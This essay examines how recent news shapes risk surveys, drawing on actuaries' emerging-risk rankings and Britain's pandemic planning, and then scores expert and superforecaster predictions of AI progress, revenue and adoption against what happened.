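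Yet the preparations fell short. In October 2016 the British government held a three-day exercise called Cygnus, in which ministers and officials responded to a simulated severe influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that the country's plans and capacity were insufficient. Many of their recommendations had not been carried out when COVID-19 arrived more than three years later, partly because officials had moved to planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. Outside experts did not notice how serious the gaps were. The Global Health Security Index, published by two American organisations in October 2019, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second in the world for preparedness. Both then suffered more deaths per head from COVID-19 than most other rich countries.

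The public inquiry under Heather Hallett reported in July 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had assumed that the next one would be influenza. They had stockpiled antiviral drugs that do not work against a coronavirus, and they had given little thought to mass testing or stopping the spread because they expected influenza to move too fast to contain. The register did have a separate entry for new infectious diseases, but the 2017 edition suggested that such an outbreak might cause up to 100 deaths in the United Kingdom, where COVID-19 went on to kill more than 200,000 people.

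A strict scorer would therefore count the register's best-known warning as a false alarm, since no influenza pandemic occurred, and its entry for new diseases as a serious underestimate. The Forum's single entry for infectious disease clearly covers COVID-19, but it is less useful to a planner because it doesn't indicate whether to buy antiviral drugs, masks or ventilators. The British planners needed something in between, such as a plan for any virus that spreads through the air, with variants for fast and slow ones. They had some of the material for such a plan, because in February 2016 officials had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus, and had discussed contact tracing and quarantine.

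The British case also limits how much the Forum's ranking can be blamed for governments' lack of preparation. If respondents had ranked infectious disease first in January 2020, governments would have had only two months to act, and the British government was not ready even after keeping pandemics at the top of its own list for more than ten years. A high ranking can draw attention to a danger, but someone still has to pay for masks, run exercises and check a year later whether the faults those exercises exposed have been fixed.

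## How to tell whether answers follow the news

Brende blamed the neglect of pandemics on a tendency that psychologists have studied since the 1970s, which implies that survey answers will follow the news. A ranking that follows the news can still be right, because the news also reports real changes in danger. The actuaries' survey is the best one for trying to separate the effect of news coverage from that of real changes in danger, because its organisers asked nearly the same questions from 2008 to 2025 and sometimes repeated them within months.

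### Availability and the finite pool of worry

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. In one of their experiments, participants listened to a list of 39 names, made up of 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. One group wrote down the names they remembered, on average 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Another group said whether they had heard more men or more women, and 80 of its 99 members wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

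A better-known experiment from the same article is less convincing. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether K and four other consonants appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most people said the first, although all five are more common in third place, presumably because words that begin with these letters come to mind more easily. But most English consonants appear more often in first place, so someone who relied on that general rule would make the same mistakes without recalling any examples.

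In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic linked such errors to the news. They counted reports of deaths in two American newspapers on opposite coasts and found that both covered murders, accidents and disasters heavily but gave little space to diseases, which kill far more people. Readers' estimates of how often each cause kills tracked this coverage even after accounting for the true numbers. The same comparison works for a risk survey. If concern about a risk rises with news coverage while the danger stays the same, respondents are following the news. If coverage and danger rise together, the survey alone can't show which one they responded to.

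A second idea is that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new threat makes them worry less about the old ones. R. Dale Hall, who co-wrote the actuaries' 2026 survey, offered this in The Actuary's *The Risks Reshaping 2026* as one reason climate change had dropped out of the top five emerging risks. He also suggested recency bias, after the first year in ten in which no hurricane struck the continental United States. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

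The evidence for a finite pool of worry is mixed. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed more than 1,800 British people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, when COVID-19 should have left little room for other worries, and found no drop in concern about climate change. Later research by Elke Weber, who had popularised the idea, and colleagues suggested that people paid less attention to climate change during the pandemic but did not worry about it less.

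### What a forced choice does by itself

The shares of actuaries naming each risk as the top current one add up to 100%, so one worry can seem to displace another even if nobody's capacity for worry is limited. For example, US stock prices fell by a third in February and March 2020, but the share naming financial volatility as the top current risk dropped from 10% in 2019 to 6% in November 2020, its lowest on record (Schraub and Rudolph 2025, *18th Emerging Risk Survey*). Nearly half of the respondents chose the pandemic. When asked for their top five emerging risks, slightly more respondents included financial volatility than the year before, 31% compared with 29%.

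A reader can partly correct for this by leaving out the risk that jumped and recalculating the others:

adjusted share = share ÷ (100% − share of the risk that jumped)

Pandemics took 2% of the votes in 2019 and 48% in 2020. Among people who did not choose pandemics, the share choosing financial volatility was 10 ÷ 98, or about 10%, in 2019 and 6 ÷ 52, or about 12%, in 2020, so it was at least as common a choice as the year before. This correction assumes that people who chose pandemics would otherwise have voted like everyone else. That may be wrong, but the correction is better than reading the raw shares as levels of concern.

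Allowing five choices reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, because a respondent who has used all five has to drop one to add another. Between 2019 and 2020, the share of respondents who chose instability in China fell from 23% to 15%, and the share who chose demographic change fell from 33% to 25%. Rudolph attributes most such drops to the surge in votes for pandemics. This is especially plausible for China, because its economy had just shrunk for the first time in decades and respondents had little apparent reason to consider it safer.

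A dominant risk may also have crowded out tropical storms in 2020, when nobody named them as the top current risk despite a record hurricane season. No single risk dominated the answers after Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck the United States in autumn 2024, and 4% of respondents named tropical storms.

### The repeat survey of May 2025

The closest thing to a natural experiment came when the actuaries repeated their questions in May 2025. The full survey had run from 7 to 25 November 2024, just after Donald Trump's election. By May, new tariffs had shaken financial markets, and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza were still going on. *18th Annual Survey of Emerging Risks* (Schraub and Rudolph, 2025) reports answers from 150 people in May, compared with 201 in November. The share who named financial volatility as the top current risk rose from 12.2% to 36.2%, while the share who named wars fell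 from 13.2% to 2.0%, or about three people.

The last two columns of the table apply the correction above, leaving out everyone who chose financial volatility.

| Top current risk | November 2024 | May 2025 | Adjusted, November | Adjusted, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial volatility | 12.2% | 36.2% | – | – |
| Wars | 13.2% | 2.0% | 15.0% | 3.1% |
| Climate change | 10.1% | 7.4% | 11.5% | 11.6% |
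| Disruptive technology | 7.9% | 1.3% | 9.0% | 2.0% |
| Cyber and networks | 7.4% | 2.0% | 8.4% | 3.1% |
| Globalisation shift | 7.4% | 14.8% | 8.4% | 23.2% |

The unadjusted share for climate change fell by more than a quarter, but the adjusted share did not change, so the rise of financial volatility can account for the whole drop. It can't account for the drop in the share for wars, which fell by about four-fifths even after the adjustment. Another question in the repeat survey let respondents name several scenarios that worried them, so choosing one did not rule out another. The share worried about war or regional conflict still fell, from 21.1% in May 2024 to 9.3% in May 2025, while the share worried about an economic slowdown rose from 21.1% to 58.7%. Both surveys took place in May, so the time of year doesn't explain the change.

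The wars themselves had not become much less dangerous by May. Schraub and Rudolph suggest that respondents may have grown used to wars far from North America. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June.

The people who answered in May were not the same group as in November, and Schraub and Rudolph don't report how many took part both times. This matters because answers depend heavily on where people work. Among the senior executives surveyed in January 2026, Bean and Hall found that 63% of those at life insurers (only about 16 people) chose financial volatility as the top risk for the year, compared with 16% of those at property and liability insurers. A survey that reached more life insurers could therefore show a large rise in financial volatility even if nobody had changed their mind. That probably didn't happen in May 2025. People working in life insurance made up 37% of respondents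 that month, compared with about 38% of those who stated their field in November. The share working in property and liability insurance was somewhat higher in May, which should have lowered the figure for financial volatility.

When a sample is small, the researchers who code the answers also have a lot of influence on the results. Failed and failing states rose from 2% of current-risk votes in 2023 to 8%, or about 15 votes, in November 2024. According to Schraub and Rudolph's own list, 12 of those votes came from people who had ticked "other" and written in a worry, often about American politics, which the researchers then reclassified as failed and failing states. The election was certainly on respondents' minds, but hardly anyone had ticked the failing-states option.

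Questions about emerging risks ask respondents to look beyond the usual business plan of three to five years, so the answers should be less sensitive to a bad spring on the stock market. Schraub and Rudolph conclude that these answers stayed "relatively stable". When respondents chose up to five risks, financial volatility rose from 6.3% to 10.5% and wars fell from 9.8% to 5.9%. (In the published table of these results, the two figures for wars are in the wrong order, and a drop in failing states from 3.9% to 2.0% appears as an increase. The accompanying chart and the November results make the direction clear.)

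Those figures moved much less than the current-risk figures, mainly because they are shares of all the choices made. If every respondent made five choices and included the same risk, that risk would reach only 20%. In November, 188 people made 892 choices, or about 4.7 each, so multiplying a risk's share of choices by 4.7 gives the share of respondents who chose it. If people made as many choices in May, financial volatility rose from about 30% of respondents (6.3% of choices) to roughly 50%, and wars fell from about 46% (9.8% of choices) to 28%. These changes are about as large as those in the current-risk answers.

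Answers about the single most important emerging risk, meaning the greatest danger of the more distant future, also changed a lot. The share of respondents choosing financial volatility rose from 6% to 19% in six months. However, of the five most frequently chosen emerging risks, only wars dropped out of the top five. Respondents evidently kept much of their long-term list but reordered it considerably after one turbulent spring.

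Respondents distinguish the near future from the distant future to some extent. The Actuary reports that in the January 2026 survey, only 24% of the executives who chose a geopolitical risk for the year ahead also chose one for three or more years ahead. For technological risks, the figure was 76%. If people had simply projected the latest headlines into the future, the geopolitical figure should have been much higher, since tariffs and wars were in the news every day.

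The mid-year survey is partly meant to reduce the influence of recent events on the results, according to The Actuary's *Spotting Potential Hazards on the Horizon*. A second survey doesn't make either set of answers less biased, but it shows how quickly the answers change. It would be more useful if the organisers compared the same people's answers over time, which may be feasible because about half of the November 2024 respondents had taken part in earlier years.

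### Does the price of oil anchor the answers?

Rudolph writes, more specifically, that share prices, the oil price and the euro-dollar exchange rate "seem to anchor perceptions of risk". Anchoring means that people's judgements shift towards a number they have in mind. The oil price is the easiest of the three to test, because the list of risks includes an oil or energy price shock.

| Survey | Oil price, dollars a barrel | Respondents naming an oil shock among up to five risks |
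|---|---|---|
| April 2008 | 113.70 | 57% |
| November 2008 | 68.10 | 39% |
| December 2009 | 77.04 | 45% |
| October 2010 | 84.49 | 40% |
| October 2011 | 78.93 | 32% |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.8, but with only five pairs of numbers, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in ten. The result also depends almost entirely on the April 2008 survey, when both the price and the concern were extremely high. Without that survey, the correlation is −0.05.

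Later years don't fit well either. The oil price rose from $92 in 2012 to $102 in 2013, but the energy shock's share of all choices fell from 7% to 2%. The price then halved between 2014 and 2015, and the share stayed at 3%. Over all 18 full surveys up to 2024, the correlation between price and share is about 0.6, or 0.44 without the first survey. The two seem related, but much more loosely than the first five surveys suggest.

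A change in the list of risks explains part of the mismatch. In 2011 the organisers added financial volatility, which they defined as unstable prices of "core products such as commodities, energy, or currency". It immediately ranked first, with 68% of respondents choosing it. Respondents worried about energy prices now had two entries to choose from, and the oil shock's share may have fallen for that reason alone.

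Respondents may be reacting to sudden price rises more than to the price itself. Between the 2020 and 2021 surveys, oil rose from $36 to $84, and the energy shock's share of choices rose from 1% to 4%. It reached 5% in 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. In 2013 oil cost $102, but it had been expensive for three years and was no longer news. This explanation fits availability better than anchoring, but two or three episodes can't establish it, and an energy shortage would also justify greater concern about energy.

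### Bias or reasonable updating

Respondents are right to follow events when naming the greatest current risk. Someone who named pandemics in November 2020 was describing the world accurately. Only answers about the future can reveal a bias toward recent events, and even then, those events may be evidence of what will happen next.

Market turmoil is the clearest case of recent events helping to predict the near future. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot observed in 1963 that large price changes tend to follow large price changes, and economists have since built standard models of risk on this pattern. A risk manager who worries more about volatility after a turbulent month is using good information, but it loses its value within weeks or months and is little help in predicting the next decade.

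Wars also persist, so a war being fought today will probably still be going on next month. But in the 1940s the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson found that the number of new wars each year, over more than a century, closely matched the pattern that independent random events would produce. The outbreak of a war in one region is therefore weak evidence about new wars elsewhere, although it can be strong evidence about the risk to neighbours and allies.

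To separate bias from reasonable updating, a reader can compare how fast concern and danger fade, using a measure of danger that doesn't depend on opinion, such as battle deaths or price swings. The reader notes how far each rose above its earlier level and how much of that rise remains a year later. If half of the extra danger remains but only a tenth of the extra concern, respondents have forgotten too quickly. They have been slow to calm down if the concern persists after the danger has passed.

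It is harder to tell whether concern was too high at its peak, because a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose every respondent puts the chance of a financial crisis at 8% and the chance of a major war at 7%, and considers them equally harmful. They all vote for the crisis. If a border incident then leads them to raise the chance of war to 9%, they all vote for war. War's share of the vote rises from 0% to 100%, although nobody's estimate has changed by more than two percentage points. A jump in votes like the one for financial volatility in May 2025 could therefore reflect modest changes of opinion.

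By this test, concern about war faded too quickly. The share of votes for wars as the top current risk rose from 6% in November 2021 to 22% in November 2023, a month after Hamas attacked Israel, and fell to 13% a year later. A surge in concern about another risk can't explain the fall, because there was none in November 2024 and votes were spread more widely than before. The world hadn't become more peaceful either. Researchers at Uppsala University counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, more than in any year since their records begin in 1946, and the number of deaths was similar to the year before. Still, a North American insurer may have had good reason to think that these wars would affect its business less than it had first feared.

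Concern about financial markets faded too slowly, if anything. The VIX, an index of the price swings that investors expect in American shares, closed above 50 in early April 2025 but was below 20 by mid-May. Yet in May respondents gave financial volatility its highest share since 2011. In January 2026 its share was still 25.1%, about twice its level before the tariffs, though by then the organisers had shortened the list and reworded the entry. Respondents may have feared another round of tariffs, which the VIX would reflect only in part. Concern about infectious disease, which vanished from the rankings within a few years of COVID-19, looks more like concern about war.

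Patterns of this kind are easy to find after the fact. The Actuary's *Looking Forward With Clarity*, published after the 2016 survey, reports that geopolitical risks had attracted more responses in even-numbered years, when Americans hold national elections. If the pattern were real, it would be good evidence that the news affects answers, because the danger of war or terrorism doesn't follow the American electoral calendar. The data fitted the pattern at the time, with geopolitical risks taking 37% of choices in 2010, 32% in 2012, 33% in 2014 and 32% in 2016, but between 26% and 29% in the odd years from 2009 to 2015. The pattern did not hold in the next two surveys, the first that could test it, as the figure rose to 34% in 2017 and fell to 28% in 2018.

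The actuaries also remind respondents about recency bias before they answer. Nobody can tell whether this helps, because everyone gets the reminder. Showing it to a randomly chosen half of the respondents would test this at almost no cost.

### Low ranks as a contrarian signal

Rudolph's contrarian reading of the list is based on the idea that respondents who pay too much attention to the latest crisis may neglect whatever comes next. The votes seem to support him. Armed conflict received 2% of the current-risk votes a month before the bombing of Iran in June 2025, and it was missing from the top five emerging risks in January 2026, weeks before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

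A low rank would be a signal, though, only if low-ranked risks occurred more often than usual. Earthquakes don't meet this requirement. They have never received more than about 2% of choices in any survey since 2008. A contrarian would have expected an earthquake every year and would have been right whenever a large one struck, but would have learned nothing about when or where. The contrarian rule also fails in the most important case in the Forum's record. In January 2007, experts ranked a collapse in asset prices first for impact, so a contrarian would have paid less attention to it.

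Schraub and Rudolph apply the idea to financial volatility, noting that it was at a recent low in November 2024 and could "rapidly reappear", as it did in April 2025. The remark can't count as a forecast, because their full report came out in July 2025, after the turmoil, and mentions the May survey on the same page. Financial volatility was also hardly neglected in November, when it was the second most common answer to the question about current risks.

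Combinations of risks are an even weaker signal. Rudolph (2022), in *Survey of Emerging Risks*, suggests that pairs of risks which no respondent chooses may be worth examining. But a list of 23 risks has 253 possible pairs, and if 200 people each picked three at random, about 24 pairs would get no votes. A pair with no votes therefore doesn't necessarily mean that risk managers have overlooked something.

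One question in the survey allows a test of the contrarian reading over many years. Respondents say each autumn whether they expect the world economy to do well or badly in the following year, and Rudolph publishes the share of optimists minus the share of pessimists for 2009 to 2022. On this question, the mood of risk managers has been of little use as a forecast in either direction. Over all 14 years, the correlation between the balance of opinion and the growth that the International Monetary Fund later recorded is about 0.05, while a contrarian signal would need a clearly negative correlation. Some individual years do fit the contrarian view very well. Pessimists outnumbered optimists in the forecast for 2021, when the world economy grew by more than 6%, and optimists were well ahead in the forecast for 2020, when it shrank. Leaving out 2020, when the pandemic upset every forecast, raises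 the correlation to about 0.3, which slightly favours the respondents over the contrarians.

The comparison with investors does hold for the cost of protection. An investor who buys unpopular shares benefits from a low price, even if the company's prospects are only average. Insurance against a disaster often becomes more expensive after one happens and cheaper in quiet years. A company that buys insurance, masks or spare parts when few others want them can save money, even though the danger is no greater than usual. Rudolph gives the example of life insurers that had planned for a pandemic and could buy assets cheaply from panicking sellers in the spring of 2020.

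A fall in the ranking is more informative for this purpose than a low rank. Earthquakes always rank near the bottom, so a company learns nothing new from their position. When a risk drops ten places in two years although the danger hasn't changed, as happened with war and disease, managers have probably moved their attention and money elsewhere, and the company has reason to check whether its emergency plan still works.

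## What experts have got right and wrong about AI

The general risk rankings offer little evidence so far on how well experts judge AI, because the World Economic Forum has listed AI separately only since its 2024 edition. Better evidence comes from surveys and tournaments in which participants gave probabilities, dates or test scores that can be checked against outcomes. These forecasts cover capability (what AI systems can do, such as winning a mathematics competition), adoption (how many people and companies use AI and what they pay for it) and harm (from lost jobs to human extinction). Most of the scored forecasts are about capability, and most of those underestimated progress.

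### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast risks to humanity, exchanged arguments and revised their answers in four stages over four months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

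By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to four AI results before they occurred.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
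| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these predictions give average Brier scores of 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The experts' individual errors are not alarming, since something with a 25% chance should happen one time in four, but all four errors went in the same direction. The errors were also not independent, because the same advances in language models improved AI performance in all four cases.

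The participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so their underestimates of AI progress weren't simply pessimism about technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million.

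Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But as in Tetlock's earlier work, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

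The two groups disagreed much more about the long term. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%, and the groups were furthest apart on AI. The experts' greater accuracy about AI progress is not a strong reason to trust them more about AI risk, because participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. About 42% of the experts had also attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement follow AI closely and worry about it, so this background could explain both the experts' better forecasts and their greater concern.

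The most and least worried participants had also given similar answers on 45 shorter-term indicators, so the outcomes of those indicators can't show which side is right about extinction.

### Eight years of asking AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers many of the same questions since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the autumn 2023 survey, which 2,778 people answered, 15% of those contacted. Half of them gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability that it would be reached by fixed years. The survey team fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

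The survey has two questions about human-level AI. One is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the other is when they will be able to do so for every occupation.

| Wave | Participants | Every task, 50% chance by | Every occupation, 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 740 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

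The expected date for "every task" moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in little more than a year, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. This looks like the recency effect in the actuaries' answers, but progress since then suggests that the researchers were right to revise their dates and may not have revised them enough. Their answers on specific abilities changed far less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year.

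The exact dates are unreliable because they depend heavily on how the question is asked. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet the 2023 survey's dates for the two are about 70 years apart. People who named years for given probabilities put human-level AI 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. That 17-year difference is larger than the shift between the two survey waves.

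The results also depend on the analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. These choices can shift a forecast by more than a decade. For the milestone of writing a *New York Times* bestseller, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives an expected date of 2059 from the 2016 wave, whereas a table in *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the writer Scott Alexander, gives 2046.

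*Forecasting AI Progress* reports a separate 2019 survey of people from the 2016 wave. Their expected date for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076, but their date for AI writing a bestseller had moved 25 years earlier, to 2034.

### Which milestones came early and which came late

In 2023, Alexander compared the researchers' median dates for 32 milestones with what had happened. For the 2016 wave, six milestones came earlier than expected and six later. AI wrote simple Python programs in 2021, five years early, but did not fold laundry or beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by the predicted dates. The researchers correctly predicted that AI would write a passable high-school history essay in 2023.

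The forecasts in the 2022 wave were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than expected and none came later. The researchers had given AI less than a 10% chance of reaching eight of the nine so soon. They did not expect AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series until 2027, although a program had beaten leading professionals in 2019. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five milestones that respondents had put between four and ten years away.

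Alexander suggests that many respondents express difficulty as a number of years, so that something that sounds moderately hard is always five to ten years away, whatever the date of the survey. This habit happened to give the right answers in 2016, but by 2022 its answers were far too late. His evidence is that the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to their original dates, and it would have moved six years if they had repeated the same number of years.

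His scoring is inconsistent in a way that affects the comparison. He counts transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video as achieved for the 2016 wave but not for the 2022 wave. If he counted them for both, eleven milestones would have come earlier than the 2022 respondents expected. If he counted them for neither, only four would have come earlier than the 2016 respondents expected and six later, so those respondents would look slightly optimistic instead of balanced. The contrast between the waves remains either way.

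The researchers' largest error was in mathematics. In 2023 they expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top journal and 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. AI solved such a problem in 2026. When AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for solving one was about 2054, roughly four years later than in the 2023 survey (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

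### The expert panel and the Riemann hypothesis

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 to collect monthly forecasts. Its 339 experts include leading computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their answers in writing, so they probably thought more about their answers than people do when ticking a box on a risk questionnaire.

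The median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%. *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) covered OpenAI's solution to one of the seven problems in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

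A forecast of 60% for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.16, which is respectable. But the score ignores the timing. If the experts thought the chance was equal in every year, 60% over about 15 years works out at roughly 6% a year:

1 − (1 − 0.60)^(1/15) ≈ 0.06

On that assumption, they gave less than a 10% chance that it would happen by the end of 2026. Anyone who expected AI to keep improving would have assigned more of the 60% to later years, and so even less to 2026. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, gave a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027.

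The panel's forecasts of test scores were also too low. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert expected AI to reach 75% on it by 2030, and Todd reports that AI reached 94% by September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a median expert forecast of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 for difficult programming problems in the LiveCodeBench Pro test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, but on a set of only 15 problems, so five correct answers were enough to match the forecast for 2030.

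The experts have since revised their views slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI most in the 2022 tournament, raised their average about twice as much. By spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

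In the same survey, participants forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. The median expert's forecast was only 18 minutes higher, with seven months of the year remaining.

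The superforecasters also predicted when AI would match them at forecasting. ForecastBench tests forecasting accuracy by comparing AI systems with a group of superforecasters who answered in 2024. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that group by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, had already objected that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where quick access to data matters more than judgement. In February it had also said that humans were well ahead on questions from prediction markets, but by July an AI system ranked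 above the superforecasters on those too.

Murphy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the average expert on the panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a figure that has been widely repeated. But the panellists had estimated what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. Someone who expects 23% of colleagues to call progress rapid may personally consider it almost certain or almost impossible. The organisers corrected the wording after a reader pointed out the difference, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

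### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who already expected rapid progress did better at forecasting near-term capability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* assesses a survey by the website AI Digest, whose 421 participants mostly came through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. They forecast the highest scores that AI would reach on five tests by the end of 2025.

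| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. After OpenAI announced its o3 model, the organisers updated some starting scores while the survey was still open, so later participants had better information. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

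Todd's article of October 2026 covers a broader range of forecasts from the previous 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI researchers underestimated it somewhat less, and that only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Things they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. He also reviews five formal forecasts of his own. Three looked likely to fall within his stated ranges, and the other two were much too low. He blames himself for assuming that progress would slow partway back to its pre-2024 trend.

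He doesn't mention that scoring forecasts before their deadline biases the results towards underestimates. The best score on a test can only rise, so a forecast for December proves too low as soon as a model beats it, even in April, but one that is too high can't be marked wrong until December has passed. Epoch AI scored the AI Digest survey after its deadline and found a more even mix of overestimates and underestimates. Even allowing for this bias, the forecasts for FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize problems were too cautious, because AI reached those milestones years before the forecast dates.

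Some of the most optimistic forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that in 2027 an AI company will do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. The most optimistic of them previously gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The new forecast is useful for scoring because it could be proved wrong within about a year.

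Forecasters on every side also tend to be overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers of his website for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. Their ranges for how AI would rank in a programming contest were so narrow and so far apart that no result could fall within more than half of them.

AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites a comparison of 1,373 resolved questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple base-rate formula on both the AI questions and the others, but the advantage was about 30% smaller on the AI questions. The AI questions may also have been more difficult to begin with.

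### Money, work and public opinion

Forecasts of adoption have a shorter record. The clearest case is revenue, which most forecasters also underestimated. The AI Digest participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. His own forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of the year, may turn out to be too high.

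About 40% of the AI Digest error came from the questionnaire, which showed participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion that included an outdated number for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median participant expected revenue to multiply by 3.4, which would have given almost $22 billion from the correct starting point. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold.

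The expert panel had a similar problem forecasting AI use at work. The median expert predicted that AI would assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, which can't be checked yet. The questionnaire gave the level at the time as 2%, but a later version of the research behind that figure put it between 1.6% and 6.6%. Most forecasters expected about 4% at the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%.

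Forecasters overestimated how much the public would care about AI. AI Digest's participants expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. People who follow AI closely can underestimate its revenue and still overestimate how quickly the rest of society will react.

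### Harm is almost unscored

The forecast of small employment effects is one of the few forecasts about harm from AI that can already be checked. Participants in the 2022 tournament also answered questions about biological and nuclear weapons, but many of the questions that have resolved were about unlikely events that did not occur, and the absence of such events is weak evidence of how well participants judged the danger.

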